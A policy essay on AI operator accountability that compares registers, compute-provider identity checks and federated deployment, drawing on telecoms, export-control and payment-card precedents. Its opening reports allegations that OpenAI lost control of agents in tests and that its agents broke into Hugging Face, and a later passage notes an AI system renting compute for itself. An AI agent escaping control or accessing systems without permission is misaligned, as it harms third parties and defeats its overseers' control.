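California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is true, outsiders could have sued over at most a third of them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state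 had singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty therefore depends on how the court counts violations. For eighty violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted each of a million misled users as a violation, they would owe $5 billion.

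Federal officials are also using existing law. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

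States won an $18 billion settlement from Meta in this way in August, over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. The safety measures Meta accepted did not bind its competitors, although Levy notes that Meta quickly urged them to adopt the same measures.

All these cases concern large companies that are easy to find. Nobody disputes that OpenAI runs ChatGPT, which the states say has nearly half of the American chatbot market. OpenAI can also pay far more than an operator worth $1 million. Attorneys general have good reason to sue such companies, because one victory could change a product that millions of people use. Reaching as many people through small operators might take thousands of lawsuits, many against firms that could not pay.

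## The case for registering every operator and refusing none

No one can sue thousands of small operators without first finding them. Supporters of registration want the state to know who runs each AI system without deciding who may run one. Anyone could start operating on the day they sent in a form. A regulator would step in only when an operator broke the rules, and it would already have that operator's contact details.

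European telecoms has worked roughly this way since 2003. Before that, Europe tried and abandoned a more lenient kind of licence, which went to every applicant who met published conditions.

### The licences of 1997

The European Union's *Directive 97/13/EC* (1997) prepared for competition in national phone markets, which most member states had to open fully by 1 January 1998. States could require individual licences or rely on general authorisations, under which a firm might have to give notice and wait up to four weeks before starting.

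The legislators preferred general authorisations. They allowed individual licences for four purposes: giving a firm radio frequencies or phone numbers, giving it rights over land, obliging it to provide a service (to remote villages, for instance), and putting special duties on firms with market power. But the same article also let states require a licence for public voice telephony, public networks and networks that used radio. Those were a phone company's main businesses, so a newcomer competing with the old monopoly could still need a licence.

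The licences came with good safeguards. Any firm that met the published conditions was entitled to one. States could cap the number only to make efficient use of radio frequencies, or for as long as they needed to make more phone numbers available. Regulators had to give reasons for a refusal, and the firm could appeal. Regulators had six weeks to decide on an application. States could extend this to four months in defined cases, and by up to four more months if firms were bidding against one another.

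The paperwork still grew. In *Information Required for Verification*, a study for the European Commission, Vandenbroucke (1999) compared what national regulators demanded before a firm could start and consulted some 180 telecoms companies. Only a small proportion of the details requested were common to three or more countries. Some regulators wanted business plans, and requests for technical descriptions and proof of competence varied widely. In all but one country, companies couldn't tell why the information was needed. They complained of inexperienced regulators, extra documents and, in at least one country, licences that a politician had to sign. They also complained of excessive fees, although the directive let regulators recover only their administrative costs, except where frequencies or numbers were scarce.

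Companies are likely to dislike paperwork, and their complaints don't show how many firms stayed out of the market. Vandenbroucke also found legitimate reasons for much of what regulators asked, such as protecting consumers or the environment. But even when a regulator can justify every question on a form, the form as a whole can keep firms out. Delay is expensive too, even when the licence is free. A start-up that spends €50,000 a month on staff and rent loses €200,000 during a four-month wait.

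Vandenbroucke recommended that regulators ask a firm for information before entry only if scarcity limited the number of operators, the firm needed individual rights such as frequencies, or it held facilities that competitors could not easily duplicate.

### What a phone company files and what it gains

The European Union's *Directive 2002/20/EC* (2002) replaced individual licences with a general authorisation for all networks and services, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2002/20* describes as its main innovation. A state could still require a firm to give notice, but the firm could begin at once. The notice could ask only for what the regulator needed to keep a list of providers:

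- proof of identity such as a company registration number
- the firm's address and contact persons
- a short description of the network or service
- an estimated starting date.

Regulators could demand much more information later, to check that a firm was following the rules, but not as a condition of entry. This stopped them from gradually bringing back the old licence by adding more questions.

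In return, the firm gained the right to provide its service and to negotiate interconnection, which lets its customers call customers of other networks. It could apply to install cables and masts, and the authorities had to consider the application. If a town council or a rival doubted its status, the regulator had a week to issue a standard declaration confirming that the firm had given notice.

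Radio frequencies and phone numbers are scarce, so the regulator still had to decide individually who could use them. It had three weeks to decide on numbers and six on frequencies, with more time for auctions and other contests. States could limit the number of usage rights they granted only where the efficient use of frequencies required it.

The regulator could also stop a firm from operating. Under the version in force from 2009, it first told the firm what it had found and heard the firm's reply. It could then order the firm to end the breach, and fine it. If the breach was serious or repeated and those measures failed, the regulator could bar the firm from operating. If there was an immediate and serious threat to public safety, security or health, it could impose emergency measures before hearing the firm, for up to three months and sometimes six. Regulators could therefore still put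 a firm out of business, which is the harshest sanction in a licensing system. The only power they lost was to stop a firm from starting.

The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018, which replaced the directive, kept general authorisation. It exempted messaging services that don't use phone numbers, such as WhatsApp, so some of the largest communications services in Europe don't have to give this notice. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, under which a firm that notified one member state could operate in all of them. That would help small firms most, since a firm with customers in ten countries may now face ten procedures. The proposal would also lengthen rights to use radio frequencies, making investment safer but giving newcomers fewer chances to obtain those rights.

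### Did more firms enter?

Counting phone companies before and after the 2002 reform could be a misleading test of its effect. Before the reform, one firm might hold several licences. Afterwards, a notice cost so little that a list could include firms that never won a customer or that closed without telling anyone. The number of names could therefore jump even if no new competitor had entered the market.

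Other things changed as well. National monopolies had ended only a few years earlier, so new firms would have kept entering the market under almost any rules. Regulators were forcing the old monopolies to share their lines, broadband was creating new businesses, and the technology crash after 2000 was bankrupting others. A better test would compare countries that already had light rules in 1999 with those that did not, and count only firms with customers.

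The reform is therefore better evidence about whether regulators can identify firms than about how many firms there will be. Regulators across Europe could keep a list of a whole industry without approving each firm on it. But phone companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because a firm that gave notice could insist on negotiating connections to other networks, and a phone company is nearly worthless if it can't reach other companies' customers.

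AI operators have no such reason to register. The pharmacy with the chatbot can run Llama without frequencies, phone numbers or an interconnection agreement, so registering would only draw attention to it. A legislature would have to create an incentive, perhaps by reducing the fine for a registered operator's first mistake or by having the government buy AI services only from registered firms.

### Two American lists

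Two American states have enacted registers that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. (The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*.)

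The statement gives the company's identity, every name under which it trades, its main address and Illinois offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and those who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50 percent, so there is often nobody to list. The developer must renew the statement every year, and sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change. The state's emergency management agency publishes the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details.

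A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A year of these penalties would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.07 percent of sales. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document, and $3 million for later ones. Filing is so easy that an honest company has no reason to risk even the small daily penalty, but a company that wanted to hide its owners might decide the penalty was worth paying.

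New York has almost the same system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large frontier developers to operate without a disclosure statement, which they file with an office in the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The act has the same daily penalty and a public list. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

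Both states charge developers "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the law, but their disclosure rules don't specify how to calculate a share. If five developers split $5 million evenly, the smallest would pay the same $1 million as the largest, and each new developer would reduce what the others pay.

Only large frontier developers must file, so these registers leave out operators like the pharmacy. The penalties are worded more broadly, applying to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines. But the same clauses refer back to the duty to file, so a court would probably limit the penalties to developers with that duty.

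### Europe's list of systems

The EU's AI Act has a different kind of register, which lists systems. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must enter their own systems if these have a use that the act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan. Operators must make entries only if they are public authorities or act for one, so a private bank that buys credit-scoring software doesn't have to register. An official could use the database to find the software's supplier, but would have to ask the supplier which banks use it.

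Providers must also register some systems that they have decided are not high-risk. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, a listed use, but concludes that its product does only a minor clerical task. The company can avoid the high-risk rules, but it must still register the product in the database. The European Commission wanted to drop this duty, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, kept the duty but cut two items from the form, the provider's summary of why the system was not high-risk and the list of countries where it was available.

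That made registration easier and left the provider just as easy to identify. It also removed information that a journalist or a rival could have used to challenge a dubious exemption. Officials can still ask for the provider's full assessment, but they have to suspect a problem first. The rules that determine which of the listed uses count as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the register will contain little information about the market before then.

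### When filing becomes approval

China has a filing system that works as a licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but in practice officials examine the application and may test the service. The company can't lawfully launch the service to the public until they accept the filing. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, companies were to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and the models had to refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions they should not answer.

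The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, so requiring approval has not limited the market to a handful of services. But the totals leave out companies that gave up or never applied because they expected a refusal. China also has a lighter procedure for operators whose applications use a model that someone else has already filed. They register the application with a local office. An operator like the pharmacy would use this route, so most of the burden falls on developers.

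Illinois and New York have not gone nearly so far, and neither law expressly lets officials refuse a disclosure statement. But both require developers to include "all the information required by" the agency or office. An official could add test results to the form and treat a statement without them as incomplete, and a developer without a complete statement is not allowed to operate. New York's office also has authority to consider further reporting requirements. Europe's telecoms rules prevented this by setting a maximum on the information officials could require on the form, and a legislature that wanted an AI register without a power of refusal could do the same. It could also make filings valid on receipt, so that operators could keep operating while officials asked them to correct mistakes.

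### Tracing an agent to a person

A register of companies is little help if nobody can tell which company is behind a particular act. Suppose an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending emails and buying things, orders 10,000 doses of insulin from a wholesaler and never pays. The wholesaler needs to know whose agent it was.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one conversation or one running agent, because the same model may be working for thousands of people at once. Anyone dealing with an instance could use its identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Similarly, each Boeing 747 has its own identity as well as belonging to a type. Chan and his colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can do a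 lot of harm, for example by making payments or contacting people.

Tobin South and colleagues worked out more of the engineering in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design builds on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. The wholesaler's computer could check that a pharmacy had authorised the agent, and that the order was within the agent's spending limit, before it shipped the insulin.

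Such a scheme can spread without a law if enough businesses refuse to deal with unidentified agents. It does nothing about an agent that gets in without permission, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It also depends on whoever issued the user's account to check who the user is, because the wholesaler can trace an order only to the name on the account, even if that name is false.

### Who would rather not be on a list

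A register of every operator would include people with good reasons to stay off it. A volunteer with a rented server can run a chatbot that explains abortion law or helps refugees deal with a hostile immigration office. Unlike a phone company, which can register its headquarters, the volunteer may have only a home address to give.

Illinois and New York keep contact details out of their published lists. The EU database must hold the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system, and most of its entries are public. A legislature could publish only an operator's trading name and require officials to record a reason each time they look up the rest. It could also exempt private use, as the AI Act does in its definition of a deployer. These measures protect the volunteer much better from strangers than from the government that keeps the list, particularly if a later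 government has different views on refugees or abortion.

Exempting small operators from the register would protect more of them, but it would defeat much of the register's purpose. Large operators are already easy to find, so the register is most useful for the small ones, some of which are running scams.

### False entries

A swindler can register under a false name. Even a true name may lead only to a shell company with no money, no staff and a director who knows nothing about AI. American officials have had trouble with inaccurate entries in their database of phone companies' plans for stopping robocalls. The daily penalties in Illinois and New York apply to false statements, but officials must first discover that a statement is false and find whoever made it.

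Some checks are simple. A computer can compare a company number with the official companies register in seconds, and a letter with a code shows whether anyone collects post at the address. Stronger checks, such as certified documents or interviews, bring back the burdens of a licence, which is why Vandenbroucke advised regulators to avoid requiring certified copies. Stronger checks may also exclude an honest foreign student without stopping a criminal who buys ready-made companies.

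Even if nobody verifies the register, a law requiring operators to register lets officials shut down an unregistered service without first proving that it hurt anyone, provided they can reach whoever hosts it. Registration also works well on operators who are careless rather than dishonest, probably including the pharmacy that gave a parent the wrong dose. For operators who lie, officials need independent evidence, such as a record of who pays for the chips.

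## The case for identifying operators through their computing suppliers

An operator can give a register a false name, but if it rents its chips, someone has to pay for them. Compute providers have a contract with each customer, bill it and can switch off its machines. Supporters of supplier checks would require providers to verify their customers' identities. The state could then find an operator by asking its supplier, without requiring the operator to register or get a licence.

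Identifying operators through their suppliers is attractive because a few hundred firms rent out AI chips, far fewer than the operators who depend on them. Suppliers could also help enforce orders. If an operator on another continent ignores a fine, the authority could have the operator's servers cut off, as long as the company that owns them is within the authority's reach.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

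*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how such checks could work in the United States. The scheme was meant to let the government know who was training the most capable models, and most customers would never have noticed it.

A customer would need a full identity check once it had bought a certain number of computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Cloud customers pay by the hour for each chip, so the provider could calculate the total from its own bills without looking at the customer's code or data. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second can perform 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, and the provider would multiply that figure by the number of chip-hours billed. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached 50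 percent of the threshold and another at 80 percent. A customer that reached 100 percent without passing the check would lose access.

For the check, the company would supply proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name its key staff and everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would compare these details with official registries, and ask what the computing was for and whether the company planned to rent it to anyone else. Afterwards the provider would watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the company had said it would only run a model.

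The provider would keep these records but report only customers that fitted a "high-risk" profile. A customer might fit it by being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern, or wanting far more computing than the leading models needed. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could order providers to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and fine providers that neglected their duties. Egan and Heim add that the check should stop an AI system from renting computers for itself, since an AI system is not a legal entity.

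They also suggest that providers could ask customers to confirm that they follow safety and security standards, if those standards became mandatory. But a developer that can't rent chips until it has shown that it is safe needs permission to operate, even if that permission comes from a company like Amazon. Supplier checks avoid imposing this requirement only if they do no more than identify the customer.

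### The proposed rule of January 2024

American officials began work on identity checks for cloud customers before Egan and Heim published their paper. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, say the work stalled when the industry objected. President Biden's 2023 order on AI revived it, and the department published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

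Under the proposal, each cloud company would need a written programme for verifying its foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them. The company would collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services ran similar programmes, and close the account of any that did not.

If the company learned that a foreign customer might train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, it would have to report the planned amount of computing, the start and end dates and the customer's security practices. The department could order the company to restrict or close accounts. The maximum penalty was 20 years in prison.

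The law firm WSGR warned that the definition of a large model was loose enough to cover nearly every foreign customer that trained one. The definition of a cloud company was also unclear, and WSGR expected it to include smaller firms. American customers would also have had to give some information, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

The department planned to finish the rule in 2024 but did not. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports about training, and there seems to be no final version of the rule.

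### The rule of November 2026

Officials later returned to the problem through export controls on chips. American law already required a licence to ship advanced chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't import the chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre.

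The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials consider applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

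Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule deals with some obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a large customer's work among several buildings. An owner that takes on such a customer after buying the chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

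The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access is an export control. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It is not meant to hold operators responsible for harm.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 units

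Total processing performance, or TPP, measures how fast a chip can calculate. Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as 4, 8 or 16 bits, and work faster with shorter ones. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that TPP is the number of bits multiplied by the number of operations per second, in trillions. If a chip can use several formats, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 8 × 1,979 = 15,832. It therefore takes about 758 H200s to reach a total TPP of 12,000,000.

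| Nvidia chip | Bits × trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 8 × 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 | 4 × 10,000 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 4 × 15,000 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia links GB300s in groups of 72, so fewer than three groups are enough to reach the threshold. At the rental prices IFP listed in December 2025, a customer at the threshold would pay roughly $10 million a year, which is a lot for a pharmacy. Even if a pharmacy's chatbot needed a whole server with eight H200s, it would use only about 1 percent of the computing power set as the threshold.

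Two customers at the threshold may not have equally useful computers. The 758 H200s can perform about 50 percent more 8-bit operations than the 200 GB300s, and when IFP wrote, developers were not known to train their leading models using 4-bit numbers.

TPP also measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures total computing. It would take 200 GB300s more than three years, running nonstop at full speed on 8-bit numbers, to perform 10^26 operations, the amount that makes a developer "large" under the laws of three American states. The export rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than those state laws.

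### What an accountability law could borrow

Some parts of the November rule would also help hold operators to account. It requires data centres to look into a customer's direct and indirect owners, which makes it harder for an operator to hide behind a subsidiary. It also counts linked data centres together and covers later changes of use, and both provisions would be just as useful in a law about dangerous systems.

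The trigger for the licence requirement would not suit an accountability law, because it depends on where a customer's parent company is. An American company could rent a million chips and run a reckless service without its supplier needing a licence, while a Chinese company running a harmless service on 201 GB300s would need a licensed supplier. An accountability law would have to cover customers of every nationality and data centres inside the United States. It would also have to make providers keep customer records that investigators could consult after an accident.

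Suppliers reacted to the rule within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for one of Nvidia's leading chips were falling.

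Suppliers evidently respond quickly to pressure, but it is less clear whether they also dropped lawful customers out of caution. The same rule requires a separate licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so a manufacturer that stopped shipping there may just have been obeying it.

### Operators that suppliers can't see

The pharmacy's chatbot runs on chips that its host rents, so the compute provider would know the host's name but not the pharmacy's. If the pharmacy bought access through a service such as OpenRouter, another company would sit between the pharmacy and the host. Investigators could still trace the pharmacy if every company in the chain had to verify its own customers, as the 2024 proposal required of foreign resellers. But the duty would then fall on hosts as well as compute providers and would have to cover customers that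 spend a few hundred dollars a month.

Egan and Heim's scheme covers the training of models and leaves everyday use to possible later rules. Everyday use would be harder for a computing provider to spot. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and the developer usually has to negotiate for them in advance. An operator that answers customers' questions can spread the work over many small machines, because one conversation doesn't depend on another. The provider may not be able to tell what those machines are doing. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

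Customers can also split their orders, as bank customers have split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. A developer that buys 30 percent of the threshold amount from each of five providers has bought 150 percent in total, but none of the providers has received even the 50 percent warning. Splitting a training run this way is slow and awkward, but splitting everyday use is easy.

Providers could catch the developer by comparing customer lists, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest.

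An operator that owns its chips has no compute provider. The largest such operators are technology giants that train models in their own data centres. Egan and Heim think the government would probably need new legal authority to cover them, though it could easily find them. The smallest are individuals, such as a volunteer who runs an open-weight model on a home computer. No cloud company will have a record of that volunteer, or of a swindler who works the same way.

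Some chips go missing before anyone can ask who uses them. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. These figures include ordinary servers, and China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it ships them. But if people were smuggling chips, we would expect goods to reach China through a third country. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

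### When capable models need less computing

A threshold for training works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Egan and Heim foresaw that the government might have to lower their threshold if methods improved, and wanted it to review the figure regularly.

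Lowering the threshold means investigating smaller customers, most of whom are doing nothing dangerous. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, or one twenty-seventh as much. Providers will no longer notice the people who train such a model unless the threshold falls too, and then they will have to investigate customers one twenty-seventh the size. Egan and Heim relied on a high threshold to keep the burden on companies that could afford it.

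In 2023 they similarly expected the scheme to affect a small number of well-staffed providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Since then many smaller firms have begun to rent out AI chips, and a firm needs only 200 GB300s to supply a customer at the November threshold.

### What cloud companies learn about their rivals

Supplier checks could concentrate the market without reducing the number of operators, by strengthening the companies that operators depend on. The three companies that hold most of the cloud market also sell AI services, so many of the customers they would have to check are their competitors.

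Suppose a start-up tells Google's cloud division when it will train a model, how much computing it will use and who its investors are. Google's AI division could use this information to bring forward a rival product or approach the investors. The cloud division would know the dates and the amount of computing anyway, since it rents out the chips. The check would add the owners, the purpose and, under the 2024 proposal, the customer's history of security breaches. Even without such a law, Federal Trade Commission staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships with AI developers could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get.

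The power to refuse service may matter more. A provider that faces prison sentences for missing a bad customer, and no penalty for rejecting a good one, has a strong incentive to reject doubtful cases. Some of Egan and Heim's warning signs, such as unclear funding, would fit many honest start-ups. An applicant can usually appeal if a government agency refuses a licence, but a customer whose supplier closes its account may get no explanation, and can't easily tell whether the supplier was being cautious or wanted to get rid of a competitor.

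The customer could move to another provider, but moving data and software between clouds is expensive. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. If the cost of the checks drove small providers out of business, many of their customers would move to the large cloud companies, and all customers would have fewer providers to choose from.

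Operators outside the United States also have reason to worry about the American government. Allison and Triolo describe a report by French AI experts, who warned President Macron that the proposed checks threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". A French operator could lose access to computing because of an American government decision that no French court can review.

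### Limiting the suppliers' power

Supporters' main answer is a high threshold. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year under an exemption for small quantities, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. That was enough for about 1,700 H200s. Nobody enforced the rule before the November rule rescinded it. Such a threshold spares small customers, but nobody then verifies who they are, so most operators remain unidentified.

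Egan and Heim suggest putting every cloud customer through a light check and only those above the threshold through the full one. For most customers, the light check might need little more than a name, an address and a payment from a bank account in the same name, since the bank has already verified the account holder's identity. This would not stop a determined criminal, but it would give investigators somewhere to start.

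Legislators could also forbid a cloud company's compliance staff to share the information with the people who build and sell its AI models, and fine the company for violations. Such a ban is hard to police from outside, so it is safer for the cloud company not to have the information. Allison and Triolo propose that developers report their training runs to their own governments, and that cloud companies only confirm that a report exists. Governments could then share selected details with one another. This would also meet much of the French objection.

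An independent verifier could do the same for identity. An operator would show its documents to a firm that sold no computing and no AI, and receive a numbered certificate. The cloud company would see that the certificate was valid, and an authority investigating an accident could use the number to get the names of the operator and its owners from the verifier. An operator with four suppliers would go through one check instead of four, and a small provider could accept certificates instead of setting up a compliance department. The verifiers would also need supervision, because a firm paid by the operators it checks may attract more of them by checking less.

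A certificate would not help an operator if its supplier still refused to serve it. Legislators could therefore require large cloud companies to serve any certified customer that paid its bills, unless they could give a specific reason for refusing, and let the customer appeal to a regulator. The companies would still need the right to act immediately against a customer using their machines to attack somebody, and the customer could appeal afterward.

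## The case for many independent operators running shared models

When cloud companies have to verify operators, they police firms that may be both their customers and their competitors. Supporters of federated deployment would have operators police one another instead. They accept that perhaps only a few firms can afford to develop leading models, but see no reason for only those firms to run them. Hospitals, cities and small firms could each run a copy of a shared model under common rules. Together, they could cut off any operator that broke the rules.

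Researchers have no settled meaning for "federated deployment". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closest with "federated governance", in which several organisations deploy AI agents under a common framework and none of them governs the whole. The trade glossary NHIMG uses almost the same phrase for a single organisation that sets AI policy centrally and leaves its departments to carry it out. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) uses "federated" for computing that several organisations do together, sometimes without a shared control system. Federated deployment also differs from federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without moving their data (*Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies*, 2018).

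### A hospital, a city and a small firm

Suppose a hospital, a city and a firm with six employees each run their own copy of the same open-weight model. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, the city to answer questions about housing benefits, and the firm to draft letters for tenants facing eviction. All three belong to a federation whose 300 members elect a board to write the rules.

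GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*, a guide to federated learning, says members should agree in advance on matters such as how a participant joins, how the others can suspend it, who is responsible for security and who may see the logs. For clinical AI, *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) adds that an agreement should cover the approval of updates and name the institutions that must correct faults.

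To join, the firm proves its legal identity, names a contact and lets the federation test its copy of the model. It must then log its conversations, its instructions to the model and every change of version. Tenants' letters are private, so the firm keeps the logs itself and sends the federation only a digital fingerprint of each day's file, a short code calculated from the contents. If the firm later alters the file, the fingerprint will no longer match. The fingerprint can't show whether the firm logged everything.

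The federation also sends the same 150 test questions directly to every member's copy. Suppose the hospital's and the city's copies get 90 percent right and the firm's gets 62 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about ten points on 150 questions, so something is probably wrong with the firm's installation. If all the copies do badly, the fault is more likely in the model. If the firm's copy does well but its letters still give tenants the wrong deadline, the firm should check its own instructions. Comparing members helps attribute faults, which a licence or register does little to help with.

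Testing hosts once, on admission, would not be enough. He and colleagues repeated their tests of competing hosts 13 and 43 days after the first round to find the cheapest host that was both accurate and reliable. That host changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases by day 13, and in 2 of 18 between day 13 and day 43. Some hosts had recovered from outages, others had limited their customers' use or left the market, and a few had become less accurate. The federation also could not rely on hosts' descriptions of their installations, because two hosts that advertised the same degree of compression could differ sharply in accuracy.

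If the firm fails a test, the federation explains the problem and gives the firm two weeks to fix it. In an emergency, the federation can suspend the firm first and hear its side afterwards. The firm can appeal to a panel that excludes its competitors and anyone who made the original decision.

If all this costs $3 million a year, the average member pays $10,000. Members could pay according to use, with the hospital paying $60,000 and the firm $1,000. The firm could hardly build its own testing programme for $1,000 a year.

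### Banks that answer for their merchants

Payment-card networks have long relied on their members to supervise other businesses. When somebody pays a merchant by card, the merchant's bank, called the acquirer, collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The acquirer chooses which merchants to admit, and Visa holds it responsible for overseeing them and the agents that serve them, and for any losses that either incurs. Visa can therefore leave the vetting of merchants to acquirers, because they will lose money if they do it badly.

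The networks also watch the results. Merchants and acquirers with too many disputes or too much fraud can face fees under a programme that Visa launched in April 2025, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. Mastercard's newest rules took full effect in July 2026. They require acquirers to scan a new merchant's website before its first payment and to investigate certain warning signs within 72 hours, as Cartis Payments' *The burden is shifting. Do we applaud or condemn Mastercard?* explains.

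Mastercard's rulebook of June 2026 sets fines of up to $25,000 for a member's first violation in the most serious category, rising to $100,000 for the fourth within a year. Mastercard can audit members and charge them for it, and can expel a member without notice for breaking the law or for conduct that Mastercard believes in good faith threatens its reputation. An expelled bank still owes its debts and must help its merchants move to another bank. An AI federation could likewise require an expelled host to help its customers move to another host.

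The appeals process is a worse model. A member has 30 days to contest a fine and may have to pay $500 to do so. The appeal goes to Mastercard's own chief franchise officer, who can decline to act and whose decision is final. Mastercard alone interprets the rules and can depart from the schedule of fines whenever it likes. Members also have less say than they once did, because banks owned Mastercard and Visa until the networks sold shares to the public in 2006 and 2008, respectively.

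Mastercard can also expel a member whose business is much smaller than its approved plan described. That may make sense for banks, but in an AI federation the same rule would threaten small operators like the tenants' letter service.

### Servers that block one another

Mastodon is a social network resembling Twitter. Anyone can use its free software to run a server, and people on one server can follow people on others. It is part of the fediverse, a group of social networks whose servers exchange messages in a common format. Each administrator makes the rules for their own server. No central organisation sets rules for all of them, as Mastercard does for the banks that issue its cards. If people on another server harass an administrator's users, the administrator can complain to whoever runs that server or block it entirely.

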